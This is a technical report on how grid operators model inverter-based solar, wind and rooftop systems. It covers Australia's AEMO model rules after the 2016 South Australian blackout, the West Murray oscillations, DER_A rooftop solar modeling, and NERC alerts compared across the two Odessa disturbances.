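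Open generic models avoid dependence on one company. *Generic IBR EMT Model* (2023), from the electricity industry research institute EPRI, proposes them for studies of future grids, education, and existing plants without an EMT model. EMTHub's *DLL Examples* includes an EPRI model that uses the IEEE/CIGRE interface, along with a small program that imitates a simulator's calls. Anyone can read, change and run that code.

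EPRI based its model for solar and battery plants on the performance that the IEEE 2800 standard requires. Such a model is useful for designing rules, but it would not show the faults of a plant that does not meet the standard. NERC advises against using generic EMT models to represent specific plants in reliability studies. Manufacturers can make generic models closer to real equipment by contributing part of their design, as Tesla did when it provided the main control algorithms for an open plant-controller model from NREL, a US national laboratory. NREL intends that model for long-term studies where no manufacturer's model is available.

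A contract can provide access to information that the manufacturer will not publish. AEMO's rule shows that manufacturers will hand over source code when a grid operator requires it, although the source code of a positive-sequence model reveals less than the firmware does. NERC recommends that owners agree on support for the plant's whole life, including what happens when the equipment is no longer sold. An owner has the most leverage before buying the inverters. ESIG suggests obtaining the EMT model before commercial operation and adding modeling to service contracts.

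Storing the files centrally would also help. In a webinar hosted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026), the company Meltran proposed a curated repository of real-code libraries, parameter sets and their versions. An engineer investigating a disturbance could then retrieve the model that was current when it happened, as long as owners had reported every change.

Planners can ask for an attestation, a signed statement about the model, to learn more about what a compiled library hides. NERC's guideline calls for one from each equipment manufacturer and another from the owner for the whole plant. The manufacturer's statement names the site and lists the control modes, the settings, and the protections that are enabled or disabled. This would fill in several of the missing details and make someone responsible for their accuracy.

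The value of a signed assurance depends on what the signatory knows. Manufacturers often lose track of a plant after commissioning, and in Utah one manufacturer's record disagreed with the owner's. The August 2025 draft of NERC's standard *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* allows for such gaps by requiring owners to list the parameters they cannot verify and explain why. That list is more useful to a planner than a blanket assurance because it shows which settings to check on site.

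## What did Australia's stricter model rules achieve?

Unlike ERCOT, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) sets numerical limits on how far a plant's response may differ from its model. South Australia had a blackout on September 28, 2016, six weeks after the Blue Cut fire, and shortly afterward AEMO asked for wider powers to require models.

### The South Australian blackout

Tornadoes damaged three transmission lines that afternoon. According to AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the storm caused five faults in 87 seconds. The faults produced six voltage dips because one line automatically reconnected while it still had a fault. In four of the dips, the voltage at the Davenport substation fell to 40 percent of normal. Protection systems cleared every fault on time.

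The wind turbines could ride through each voltage dip individually. But the turbines at eight wind farms stopped or disconnected if they entered ride-through mode more than a preset number of times within two minutes. The limit protects the turbine from mechanical fatigue and keeps the resistors that absorb energy during a fault from overheating. A ninth farm, Mt Millar, had no such limit, but its turbines go into momentary cessation during a dip and recover slowly.

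| Wind farms | Ride-throughs allowed in two minutes | Ride-throughs that day | Output lost (MW) | Limit after the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, North Brown Hill, Clements Gap, The Bluff | 2 | 3 | 198 | 6, or 15 to 19 |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | 194 | 20 |
| Mt Millar | No limit | 5 | 65 | No limit |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | 26, briefly | 10 |

The first nine farms lost 456 megawatts, more than half of the state's wind output, in less than seven seconds. High winds shut down about 35 megawatts of this. Power flowed in from neighboring Victoria to fill the gap until protection disconnected the overloaded link. South Australia lost about another 900 megawatts of imports, and the frequency fell too fast for the relays that protect the grid by cutting off customers. About 850,000 customers lost power. AEMO's simulations indicate that the state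 would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept running.

AEMO had not known about the limit on repeated ride-throughs. It was missing from the models of all the affected farms, and AEMO knew of no other wind turbine model that included it. Such an omission is especially hard to find because the trip depends on the number of recent dips as well as their depth, so the model could have matched a recording of any single fault perfectly.

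The wind farm owner AGL responded that its farms had met their performance standards and ridden through at least three faults. AEMO acknowledged that no specific requirement in the standards would have prevented the loss, so a wind farm could comply and still contribute to a blackout.

The owners soon raised the limits. On March 3, 2017, three severe faults occurred within two seconds, and the farms in the table's first row that were running stayed connected. AEMO thinks the old settings would probably have disconnected some of their turbines. This improvement came from changing the plants, before the new modeling rules existed.

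### From application to validated model

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes the rules for the grid that serves eastern and southern Australia. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) asked for the rule change on November 1, 2016, according to AEMC's consultation paper, *Generating System Model Guidelines*. AEMC's 2017 rule required companies to provide model data in more circumstances. It also required AEMO to publish what data they must submit, which AEMC justified by the need for more detailed models as the grid changed.

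Under the current rules, a new plant goes through five steps:

1. The owner negotiates performance standards with the local network company, with AEMO's input on some of them. The standards cover matters such as the response to faults and frequency changes.
2. The owner submits positive-sequence and EMT models, along with their settings and control diagrams. The data at this stage, before connection, is called R1.
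3. AEMO puts the models through its dynamic model acceptance test. AEMO and the network company also use them to study whether the plant would meet its standards.
4. The owner tests the finished plant, compares the results with the simulation and submits the corrected data, called R2, within three months of the end of commissioning.
5. The owner keeps recording grid disturbances and sends AEMO comparisons of the measured and simulated responses.

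The acceptance test resembles ERCOT's quality tests, and AEMO's *Dynamic Model Acceptance Test Guideline* (2024) similarly warns that passing does not show the plant will meet its performance standards. But AEMO also tests models with unbalanced faults and random sequences of repeated faults. The model must include the protection that limits repeated ride-throughs, with its thresholds and delays. If AEMO had enforced this requirement in 2016, it would have learned of the limit before the blackout.

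AEMO also looks for models that perform suspiciously well. It expects an EMT model to trip at full power when the short-circuit ratio is only 1, unless the owner has evidence that the real plant would stay connected. Before the test, the owner must provide a validation report or other evidence for the model, such as laboratory measurements. AEMO then also runs the model in a simulation of the wider grid.

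AEMO's *Power System Model Guidelines* (2023) require the manufacturer to confirm the equipment's response in a factory or laboratory if the plant is in a weak part of the grid or the equipment has new functions. The tested unit must be identical to the ones the owner will install. Its settings must also match, unless engineers can translate the difference into model parameters.

### How close is close enough?

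The numerical limits apply in full once measurements from the installed plant are available. The main ones are:

| Feature of the response | Largest permitted difference |
|---|---|
| Active and reactive power during the disturbance | 10% of the total change, for 95% of samples |
| Final active and reactive power | 2% of the plant's capacity or 10% of the total change, whichever is smaller |
| Rapid rises and falls | 10% of the change for 95% of samples, or 20 milliseconds, whichever is more lenient |
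| Peaks and troughs caused by switching or control sequences | 10% of the change, for 95% of samples |
| Oscillations between 0.1 and 5 Hz | 10% in frequency and damping, for 95% of samples |

These limits would reject two models from the earlier example of a 100-megawatt plant, although both passed a 10 percent limit on average error. One model missed a lasting trip of ten inverters, so its final output would be wrong by 10 megawatts, and AEMO allows at most 2. The other missed a 0.2-second stop of all the inverters. If the response to the disturbance lasts half a second, 40 percent of that model's samples would be wrong, and AEMO allows 5 percent.

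AEMO acknowledges that staged tests cannot realistically validate some protections, including the one that trips a plant when it becomes unstable. Owners have to wait for a suitable grid disturbance to validate these, as they do in North America.

AEMO or the network company can intervene when a model falls outside the limits and the inaccuracy threatens grid security, affects other users or prevents the plant from meeting its standards. They can demand more tests or a revised model, or restrict the plant's output until the model matches the plant. Lost output costs the owner money, so the owner has a reason to fix the model even after the plant has connected.

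### The oscillations in West Murray

The West Murray area covers northwestern Victoria and southwestern New South Wales. AEMO's *West Murray Technical Forum* (2020) traces its weak grid to low-capacity 220-kilovolt lines, a high density of inverters, and a distance of about 500 kilometers from the main center of demand. Synchronous generators are also far away. In such a grid, a small change in an inverter's current noticeably changes the voltage. The controls of that inverter and its neighbors respond by changing their currents, and the voltage can then oscillate.

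#### The 2019 prediction

The inverter manufacturer SMA told pv magazine Australia (*Curtailment and queueing to end SMA helps soothe West Murray woes*, 2020) that AEMO first contacted it in late 2018 about low-level oscillations. AEMO then studied the problem with detailed models of the Victorian and New South Wales grids. AEMO's *Power System Limitations in North Western Victoria* (2019) reports that five solar farms in these simulations produced sustained oscillations above the permitted limits after a fault on a single line, with every other line in service. Switching off some of the farms' inverters helped, but reducing their output with all inverters on did not.

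In September 2019, AEMO therefore limited the output of the Bannerton, Broken Hill, Gannawarra, Karadoc and Wemen solar farms, which had a combined capacity of more than 350 megawatts. It also allowed them to run only half of their inverters.

On November 30 and December 1, AEMO and the network companies switched lines in the area and measured the oscillations that the models had predicted. This is good evidence for the models because the prediction came before the test. But the results suggested that more than half of the inverters might have to stay off, so the earlier studies may have underestimated the problem.

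It is less clear whether the models first revealed the problem. *Identifying Potential Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Impedance Scan Approach* (Shah, Lu and Modi, 2024) describes an 8-hertz oscillation that AEMO had already observed in 2018, after a nearby 220-kilovolt circuit disconnected. AEMO used EMT simulations to identify the five farms as the source. It may therefore have used the models to explain an oscillation seen in the field and then to predict when it would return.

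SMA, which made the inverters at all five farms, worked with AEMO to find better settings using the wide-area model. According to AEMO's *West Murray Zone Webinar* (2020), the farms received approval in late March 2020 to change their firmware and settings. After successful tests at the plants and on the network, AEMO provisionally lifted the limits on April 24, as it announced in *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020).

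#### The oscillations after the fix

Less than four months later, AEMO identified oscillations at a higher frequency. AEMO's *High level summary of WMZ subsynchronous oscillations* puts them between 15 and 20 hertz and links the first, on August 20, 2020, to a line trip. But in *Sub-synchronous oscillations in the West Murray Area* (2023), AEMO found no clear network disturbance before an oscillation on that day, and its new analysis pointed to changes in sunlight.

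The longest oscillation in the table below comes from AEMO's *West Murray Zone power system oscillations*. Each size is the difference between the highest and lowest voltage at Red Cliffs.

| Date | Frequency (Hz) | Duration | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 20, 2020 | 19 | 40 seconds | 0.65% |
| May 25, 2021 | 16.5 | 12 minutes | 2.2% |
| Oct 28, 2021 | 19 | 6 minutes | 0.62% |
| Nov 16, 2021 | 19 | About 37 minutes | Up to 1.94% |
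| Dec 28, 2021 | 19 | 2.5 minutes | 2% |

On a 220-kilovolt line, 2.2 percent is about 4.8 kilovolts. The November oscillation was larger elsewhere, reaching 4 percent at the Wemen terminal station, according to AEMO's *Intermittent Power System Oscillations Update* (2021). It continued after 35 inverters at the Wemen solar farm tripped.

By March 2023, AEMO had reproduced the oscillations in simulation, but this is weaker evidence for the models than the 2019 prediction. Shah and colleagues warn that changing a model's parameters to reproduce an oscillation can sometimes point to the wrong source.

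Shah and colleagues therefore used a different method. In an EMT simulation, they injected small voltages at one frequency after another and measured the resulting currents. This gave them the impedance, or ratio of voltage to current, of both a solar farm (Zi) and the grid around it (Zg). They then calculated

L = Zg / Zi

If L equals −1 at some frequency, an oscillation at that frequency sustains itself. The path that L takes around −1 as the frequency changes shows whether oscillations grow or die out.

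Three solar farms each had a poorly damped oscillation near 17 hertz, but only in low sunlight. When connected alone to a simple grid, each became unstable at a short-circuit ratio of about 2.1. In the model of the wider grid, one farm was the main source of the oscillation. The oscillation still died out when that farm had low sunlight and the other two had high sunlight, but it grew when all three had low sunlight.

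The manufacturers' models therefore contained the behavior that caused the oscillations, and the difficulty was simulating the right combination of conditions. Checking many combinations is slow, since a single scan of the wider grid took two to four days. The accuracy limits may not have helped either, because the limit for oscillations normally applies only up to 5 hertz, although AEMO can extend it to 25 hertz for inverter plants.

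A manufacturer had developed a possible fix by March 2023, and the network company was preparing to install it at the affected plants. AEMO published a further technical note on the root cause in July 2025, according to its *Power System Oscillations* page.

### Delays and complaints

The 2019 limits also held up other projects. In February 2020, AEMO counted five plants in commissioning, 15 committed projects and 25 applications in West Murray, in addition to the five restricted farms. pv magazine Australia's *Collaborative digital fixes for the energy transition* (2020) reported that the connection process for about 45 projects had stopped completely. AEMO did not want to approve new plants until the existing ones had stable settings, because every later study depended on those settings.

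Owners objected that AEMO had restricted plants that were already operating. Solar Choice's *AEMO halves output from five solar farms* reported that Broken Hill had been running for four years and that people blamed AEMO, the developers or outdated market rules. SMA blamed the earlier approval process, which had let plants connect without detailed wide-area modeling. SMA had an interest in this explanation because its inverters were involved, but AEMO's own list of technical problems included "reliance on unvalidated plant performance".

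The studies also caused delays. AEMO issued a new grid model whenever a plant connected, and every developer still waiting had to repeat its assessment. Developers could not easily study the interactions on their own, because AEMO has to keep each plant's technical parameters confidential. In 2020 AEMO proposed assessing projects in a fixed order and was testing a shared modeling platform.

Acceptance testing adds to the work. According to Process Online's *Meeting AEMO requirements for model acceptance testing*, testing a single generator model takes more than 400 EMT simulations. AEMO accepts models that need up to 90 seconds of computing for each simulated second. At that speed, one computer would take 200 hours to run 400 simulations of 20 seconds each, one after another.

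The main obstacle in West Murray, however, was line capacity, which looser modeling rules would not have increased. The area's lines could carry at most about 1,700 megawatts, and developers had about 1,200 megawatts of committed projects and 3,000 megawatts of applications on top of the plants already running. Some projects did move ahead once the limits were gone. pv magazine's *Grid constraints threaten to curtail more than 1 GW of solar projects* (2020) reported that AEMO registered the 220-megawatt Limondale solar farm in July 2020.

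The five farms would probably have lost less if AEMO had found the problem before they connected, because the owners could then have changed the settings without seven months of reduced output. But even with good models, operators need measurements to know what the grid is doing at a given moment. In *PMU Cost Benefit Analysis for NSW region* (2022), AEMO said it was effectively "flying blind" without fast measurements of the oscillations, and warned that it might have to restrict plants in advance, as it had in 2019.

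The performance standards changed again in 2025. According to gridmo's *Template* for testing projects against them, the reform was one of the most significant changes to Australian connection requirements since 2018. The new standards are mandatory for projects that had not received a response to their connection enquiry by August 21, 2025. Projects further along can choose to adopt some or all of them.

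### Comparing Australia with North America

The West Murray case shows that engineers can use detailed models of many plants to predict a problem that no test of a single plant would reveal, and then find settings that solve it. Such a study was not possible everywhere in North America. For example, PacifiCorp had no EMT models of the solar plants that failed in Utah in 2023.

The case does not show that Australian plants ride through faults better than American ones. The West Murray plants oscillated together on a weak grid, while most of the American plants tripped or stopped injecting current after a single fault. A country could predict one of these problems well and the other poorly. Comparing the number of large disturbances would not be fair either, because that number depends on the size of the grid, the number of inverter plants and the rules for reporting events.

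The effect of the modeling rules cannot be isolated within Australia either. After the blackout, the wind farms changed their settings, and AEMO restricted flows on the link to Victoria and required a minimum number of synchronous generators in South Australia. Each of these measures could have reduced the risk of another blackout even if the models had stayed the same.

A better comparison would run recorded faults through approved models from both countries and count how many matched the plants' actual responses within the same error limits. Australian owners already have to send AEMO comparisons of modelled and actual responses after disturbances, but AEMO does not appear to have published the overall results.

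## How well do models of rooftop solar predict how much disconnects?

After calibration, models of rooftop solar can closely reproduce past losses, but there is much less evidence that they can predict new ones. Nobody submits a model of a single household's solar panels to the grid operator. Planners instead use a single model for everything behind a substation. A fault near a city can disconnect a large share of its rooftop systems at once. On March 3, 2017, faults about 12 kilometers from Adelaide disconnected 41 percent of the South Australian systems in one sample.

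### Why planners model thousands of systems as one

A distributed energy resource (DER) is a generator or battery on the local distribution network, such as a rooftop solar system. Planners used to subtract DER output from customers' demand and model only the difference, called the net load. An example in NERC's *Parameterization of the DER_A Model for Aggregate DER* (2023) has 80 megawatts of demand and 40 megawatts of rooftop solar at one substation, so the net load is 40 megawatts. If a fault trips all the solar, the grid suddenly has to supply 80 megawatts, but a model of only the net load cannot show this increase. EPRI therefore advises planners to model DERs explicitly.

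Modeling every system separately would require the settings of each inverter and the layout of the wiring between them, which planners rarely know. In North America, they instead use DER_A, a simplified version of the standard library models for large plants. A WECC working group approved it in March 2018. It still has 10 state variables and up to 48 parameters, according to *Observability and parameter estimation of a generic model for aggregated distributed energy* (2025).

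For rooftop systems, NERC recommends placing DER_A inside a composite load model, which represents the customers behind a substation. The composite model contains motors, other loads and one equivalent feeder, with DER_A at the far end of the feeder, next to the load. Larger solar plants close to the substation, typically 0.5 to 20 megawatts, have their own model.

### The partial-trip rule

As in a large plant, the inverters along a feeder don't all trip at the same point. DER_A approximates this with four main settings for low voltage:

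- **vl1** is the voltage at which the first units drop out.
- **vl0** is the voltage at which all units have dropped out.
- **The delay** is how long the voltage must stay low before some units stay off. (The model has a separate delay for each voltage, but the default values are the same.)
- **Vrfrac** is the fraction of the dropped units that return once the voltage recovers after a dip longer than the delay.

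If the lowest voltage V is between vl0 and vl1, the share of units still connected during the dip is

c = (V − vl0) / (vl1 − vl0)

After a dip longer than the delay, the connected share is

c + Vrfrac × (1 − c)

NERC suggests default values for a region where 70 percent of DERs follow the 2003 version of IEEE 1547, the US standard for small generators, and 30 percent follow the 2018 version. The defaults are 0.49 pu for vl1, 0.44 pu for vl0, 0.16 seconds for the delay and 0.3 for Vrfrac. If the region has 100 megawatts of rooftop solar and the voltage falls to 0.46 pu for 0.2 seconds, c is 0.02 / 0.05, or 0.4, so 60 megawatts drop out. Of these, 18 return, leaving 42 megawatts off the grid. The table compares this with three other dips.

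| Voltage dip | Connected during the dip (MW) | Connected afterward (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 pu for 0.2 seconds | 100 | 100 |
| 0.46 pu for 0.05 seconds | 40 | 100 |
| 0.46 pu for 0.2 seconds | 40 | 58 |
| 0.40 pu for 0.2 seconds | 0 | 30 |

With these defaults, every rooftop system would return after an ordinary fault of about 0.05 seconds, unless the local voltage stayed low for longer than the fault. Real inverters can trip much faster. When engineers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) applied a deep voltage dip to Australian household inverters, those that disconnected took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds on average. Australian inverters follow a different standard, but the result shows how much the prediction depends on the delay. NERC calls its defaults a starting point and expects planners to adjust them.

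### How AEMO measures disconnections

The company Solar Analytics monitors individual household systems in Australia and records their output every five or 60 seconds. AEMO's *Behaviour of distributed resources during power system disturbances* (2021) uses these records to examine 15 voltage disturbances between 2017 and 2020. Regional samples ranged from 224 to 4,179 systems. AEMO counted a system as disconnected if its output fell by more than 95 percent for at least one reading in the few minutes after the disturbance.

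Like the control-room data from large plants, these readings may not show a brief stop. They also cannot show whether an inverter has tripped or is still connected but producing nothing.

The sample contains too many inverters from some manufacturers and too few from others. To correct for this, AEMO calculates the disconnection rate for each manufacturer with more than 30 inverters in the sample, and groups the rest together. It then weights each rate by the manufacturer's installed capacity in the region. Suppose manufacturers A and B each have half of the installed capacity, but A makes up 80 percent of the sample. If 5 percent of A's inverters and 25 percent of B's disconnect, the sample rate is 9 percent, while the corrected rate is 15 percent.

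The correction can be large. For the faults near Adelaide, it reduced the estimate from 41 to 30 percent, with a confidence interval of 10 to 59 percent. The interval is wide mainly because the sample contained few of the older inverters.

### The separation of August 25, 2018

On August 25, 2018, lightning struck the lines between Queensland and New South Wales. Queensland and South Australia both separated from the rest of the eastern grid. New South Wales and Victoria were left short of power, and their frequency fell to 48.96 hertz from a nominal 50. The frequency rose in Queensland and South Australia, which had too much power.

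The table gives AEMO's corrected estimates for inverters installed under the 2005 and 2015 versions of the Australian standard.

| State | Extreme frequency (Hz) | Rooftop output (MW) | Disconnected, 2005 standard (%) | Disconnected, 2015 standard (%) | Disconnected, all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 48.96 | 500 | 23 | 7.4 | 18 |
| Victoria | 48.96 | 850 | 19 | 5.8 | 15 |
| Queensland | 50.87 | 1,020 | 11 | 3.7 | 8.8 |
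| South Australia | 50.43 | 590 | 11 | 9.4 | 11 |

If the disconnected systems were producing as much as the others, New South Wales and Victoria lost roughly 220 megawatts of rooftop solar when they were already short of power. But the uncertainty is large. The confidence interval for Victoria alone runs from 5.6 to 28 percent.

The event also tested the trip settings that manufacturers had reported to AEMO. The 2005 standard let manufacturers set the frequency trip anywhere between 45 and 55 hertz, so in 2016 AEMO asked for their default settings and obtained them for about 45 percent of the capacity installed under that standard. During the event, the frequency stayed below 49 hertz for about one second. Based on the surveyed settings and delays, about 16 percent of the older inverters in New South Wales and 18 percent in Victoria should have tripped. AEMO excluded one manufacturer whose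 inverters disconnected unusually often, and about 13 percent of the remaining older inverters sampled in the two states tripped.

The predicted total was close to the actual one, but some inverters tripped even though their trip settings were below 48.96 hertz. AEMO suggests they may have misread a distorted voltage wave as low frequency, as inverters did at Blue Cut. UNSW had seen the same behavior in its laboratory. Of 149 inverters with unknown settings, 35 (23 percent) disconnected.

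Inverters under the 2015 standard should stay connected down to 47 hertz, but about 5 percent of those in the sample disconnected. AEMO therefore assumed in its models that newer inverters trip at the same frequencies as older ones, but at half the rate. This gives 8 percent for the August event, against an observed 4 to 6 percent, and 6 percent for a high-frequency event in South Australia in January 2020, against an observed 7 to 9 percent. AEMO cites both events as reasons for the assumption, so neither tests it independently.

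### How closely do simulations match the measurements?

AEMO also built aggregate models of how rooftop solar responds to voltage dips. It reports that they reproduce the disconnections observed in six past disturbances with errors between about −2 and +4 percent. But AEMO calibrated the models against the disturbances it had analyzed, so the comparison does not appear to be an independent test either.

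The gap between simulated and measured disconnections is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. A simulation that disconnected 30 percent of South Australia's systems in the 2017 event would match AEMO's estimate exactly, but the real figure could have been 10 or 59 percent.

The UNSW tests provide separate evidence that the losses are real. The engineers tested 27 popular inverters from 11 manufacturers, which together accounted for about 20 percent of Australia's installed capacity. They tested two of them under both standards, for a total of 29 results. Only eight rode through every phase jump, and the newer standard did not help:

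| Phase jump | Rode through, 2005 standard | Rode through, 2015 standard |
|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 9 of 9 | 14 of 20 |
| 30 degrees | 8 of 9 | 8 of 20 |
| 45 degrees | 7 of 9 | 7 of 20 |
| 90 degrees | 4 of 9 | 4 of 20 |

Most of the inverters that did not ride through the smaller phase jumps reduced their output without disconnecting. DER_A's partial-trip rule uses only voltage, so it cannot directly represent a response to a phase jump. AEMO used the inverter results to calibrate its EMT models.

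### Compliance with the inverter standards

Inverters could pass the 2015 standard's tests and still trip when the standard required them to stay on. When UNSW suddenly lowered the frequency from 50 to 47.05 hertz, five of the 20 newer inverters disconnected. The official compliance test lowers the frequency slowly, so disconnecting after a sudden drop did not mean they had failed it.

A new version of the standard became mandatory in December 2021. It specifies more precisely how inverters must measure voltage and frequency, and adds tests for voltage dips, phase jumps and rapid frequency changes. AEMO expected the new version to limit further growth in the losses, but considered retrofitting the inverters already installed too expensive.

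Even a good standard depends on the installer selecting the right settings. In four high-frequency events, only 30 to 50 percent of the systems under the 2015 standard reduced their output as required, although most inverters did so in the laboratory. Australia's Clean Energy Regulator inspected nearly 1,500 systems installed in 2019 and could see the settings of only 56 percent, partly because some were behind passwords. Of those, 32 percent had incorrect grid-protection settings and 37 percent had incorrect voltage-support settings. About 4 percent were set for another country or to an international default. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because the local network company can approve different settings.

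The same kind of error can stop a new inverter from behaving as the 2020 standard requires, if the installer leaves it on an older or foreign setting. AEMO has continued to study this. Its web page of findings, *DER behaviour during disturbances*, lists a report on compliance with the 2020 standard in 2023.

Changing settings remotely could fix existing systems without a visit to each house. In five high-frequency events, 21 to 87 percent of one manufacturer's inverters disconnected, compared with 0 to 12 percent for five other manufacturers. The first manufacturer blamed the way its inverters measured the grid and decided to update the firmware in much of its existing fleet. AEMO planned to change its model only after later disturbances confirmed the improvement. It also wanted a general way to read and change settings remotely, which would make repeat inspections easier because inspectors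 had to copy the settings by hand.

### Losses hidden in the net load

Most grid operators lack measurements from individual houses, so they look for a rise in net load after a fault. NERC first identified such a rise in the Angeles Forest disturbance of 2018. In the San Fernando event of 2020, Southern California Edison's net load rose by 5 megawatts after the first fault and 80 megawatts after the second. The second rise came from two parts of the network near the fault and lasted five to seven minutes. NERC and WECC attributed it to DERs because older ones wait about that long before restarting.

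The second fault cleared in 2.3 cycles, or about 0.04 seconds. A DER_A model with the default delay of 0.16 seconds would have shown no lasting loss unless the local voltage was slow to recover.

The change in net load understates the solar loss if the fault also disconnects customers' equipment. If 120 megawatts of solar and 40 megawatts of load trip together, net load rises by only 80 megawatts. In Los Angeles, net load fell after the San Fernando faults, and NERC and WECC attributed the drop to voltage-sensitive equipment. Some rooftop solar could also have disconnected.

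AEMO tried to separate solar disconnection from load disconnection using fast recordings from 10 feeders in Queensland. It estimated how much load disconnects when there is little sunshine, then subtracted this from the response in sunny periods. On one residential feeder, a dip to 0.75 pu disconnected an estimated 12 percent of the solar. The estimate is rough because AEMO did not know exactly how much solar was operating at the time.

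Britain had a similar problem on August 9, 2019. After lightning struck a transmission line north of London, a large wind farm and a gas plant lost output, and about a million customers lost power. Many small generators also disconnected, some because their anti-islanding protection reacted to a phase jump or a rapid change in frequency. The system operator first estimated the loss from small generators at about 500 megawatts. The regulator, Ofgem, later concluded that it could have been more than twice that.

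### What a single model leaves out

The partial-trip rule assumes that the number of connected units falls linearly as the voltage drops between two thresholds. NERC acknowledges that this does not represent any actual control. The model typically assumes a 5 percent voltage drop along the feeder, although real feeders range from about 2 to 8 percent. It also uses only the balanced part of the voltage, while most household inverters connect to a single phase. If one phase collapses to zero at the houses and the others stay normal, the model calculates a voltage of 0.67 pu and keeps every unit connected, even though about a third of the houses would have no voltage.

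DER_A can trip part of a region's solar in response to voltage, but in response to frequency it trips all or none. For the earlier example of a region with 70 megawatts of older systems and 30 megawatts of newer ones, NERC's default trip frequency is 58.5 hertz, roughly a weighted average of 59.3 for the older systems and 56.5 for the newer ones. At 59 hertz, the model would keep all 100 megawatts connected, although the older 70 should trip. At 58 hertz, it would disconnect everything, including the newer 30 that should stay on. NERC argues that this rarely matters because the frequency does not fall that low in most stability studies. It would matter in a study of a severe power shortage, and a planner could avoid the error by modeling the two groups separately.

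A model can match the total response of rooftop solar even if many inverters don't follow the standard. In South Australia in January 2020, 35 percent of the sampled systems did not reduce their output when grid frequency was high, while 12 percent disconnected. These errors nearly canceled, so the average response of the 4,006 systems was close to the standard's requirement. A model that assumed perfect compliance would have matched this event well, but could be badly wrong in one where the errors did not cancel.

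AEMO also found that systems of 30 to 100 kilowatts disconnected two to ten times as often as smaller ones, possibly because network companies require extra protection on them. A region that adds many commercial systems of this size could therefore lose a larger share of its solar than in earlier events.

### Validation since 2021

North American tests of DER_A have focused on whether the software works reliably. EPRI ran 19 simulated disturbances to check that the major programs gave similar responses. It also used the model for 138 larger DER plants, totaling 1,300 megawatts, in a study of the eastern grid. The simulations were numerically stable, but NERC does not report that EPRI compared the model with a measured loss of DERs in either exercise.

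Australia has done more with field data. UNSW (2024) reports that grid operators are adopting the analysis methods from its project with AEMO and Solar Analytics, although work to improve data access continues. A later report published by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, adds tests of electric vehicles and more inverters, and AEMO uses the results in its load models.

The models still need calibration because the mix of inverters keeps changing. The 2025 paper on estimating DER_A's parameters calls for an automated way to recalibrate the model as more systems connect. In North America, the standards that FERC approved in February 2026 require planners to compare their grid models with actual behavior at least once every 24 months. These comparisons will test the rooftop models only if planners choose events in which rooftop systems disconnected and can separate the lost solar from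 the lost load.

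## Why did the same causes of tripping come back after warnings?

The same causes came back mainly because most owners had not changed their plants. NERC's warnings were only advice, and many of the plants that failed near Odessa in 2021 were repaired only after they failed again in 2022. Several of the owners who had changed their plants ran into a second problem.

### The alerts from 2017 to 2025

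NERC has issued five alerts on inverter plants. Four were Level 2 alerts, which contain recommendations, and one was a Level 3 alert, which contains "essential actions". Companies must acknowledge an alert and answer the questions in it, but they do not have to follow its advice.

| Alert | What NERC asked for | What companies reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Level 2 | Stop solar inverters from tripping on false frequency readings | More than 6,200 MW of solar capacity was susceptible |
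| 2018, Level 2 | Eliminate or shorten momentary cessation; give planners updated models | Planners called the updated models correct, but a WECC review found errors |
| March 2023, Level 2 | Set protection as wide as the equipment allows; report each solar plant's settings | Many owners did not have the data at hand |
| June 2024, Level 2 | Keep models accurate for the plant's whole life; check their quality | Many owners again lacked the data |
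| May 2025, Level 3 | Publish performance criteria; check models against real equipment; control changes to settings and firmware | Answers were due by August 18, 2025 |

Four days before the first deadline in 2023, NERC had received worksheets from only 13 companies, a response rate of about 6 percent. It extended the deadline by a month and then reported a rate of 97 percent. The two rates are not comparable because the first matches 13 of the 217 companies that said they owned solar plants, while the second covers 1,149 responses, including 932 from companies that owned none. But by the new deadline, all but three of the solar owners had submitted a worksheet.

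The early alerts seem to have had some effect. By 2023, only 4 percent of the reported frequency settings combined an unfiltered measurement with a delay shorter than one cycle, a combination that makes an inverter very prone to false trips like those at Blue Cut. But about a quarter of the solar plants still had loss-of-synchronism protection that was likely to trip during ordinary faults, two years after such protection had caused the largest loss at Odessa.

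NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025) states that companies face no penalty for ignoring the Level 3 actions themselves. A transmission company without suitable performance criteria could answer "No Plans to Update." *September 2025 Update on NERC IBR-Related Activities* (Henry, 2025) reports that NERC also asked owners whether they had a process for comparing a plant's actual response with its model after a disturbance. A month before the alert, NERC had written that mandatory changes to FERC's standard interconnection agreements would close the gaps more efficiently.

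### The two Odessa events compared

The Odessa events come close to a natural experiment because many plants went through a similar fault twice. Surge arresters failed in the same area 13 months apart and caused voltage dips of similar depth. The table combines the losses ERCOT listed with the causes and repairs in Gravois (2022), *2022 Odessa Disturbance Update*.

| Plant | Loss in 2021 (MW) | Cause in 2021 | Change before June 2022 | Loss in 2022 (MW) | Cause in 2022 |
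|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 150 | PLL loss of synchronism | Protection disabled | 133 | Phase jump |
| C/D | 64 | Inverter overvoltage | None | 56 | Phase jump |
| E | 21 | Feeder underfrequency relay | None | 295 | Inverter overvoltage |
| F | 48 | Inverter underfrequency | None | 47 | Unknown |
| G/H | 239 | PLL loss of synchronism | Protection disabled | 0 | None |
| I/J | 205 | Inverter overvoltage | None | 196 | Phase jump |
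| K/L | 153 | Momentary cessation | Plant controller replaced | 131 | Ride-through mode off; loss of auxiliary power |
| M | 147 | Feeder overvoltage relays | Relay protection disabled | 147 | Ride-through mode off; slow recovery |
| N/O | 23 | Unknown | None | 50 | Unknown |
| U | 9 | Not given | Not given | 10 | Overcurrent |

Nine of these ten plants lost output again. (Gravois lists no 2021 loss for Plant U, so the count may be eight of nine.) Together, the ten plants lost 1,059 megawatts in 2021 and 1,065 in 2022. Plant E had added a unit in the meantime, so its two losses are hard to compare. Five plants that were not on the 2021 list lost another 645 megawatts, which accounts for almost all of the increase.

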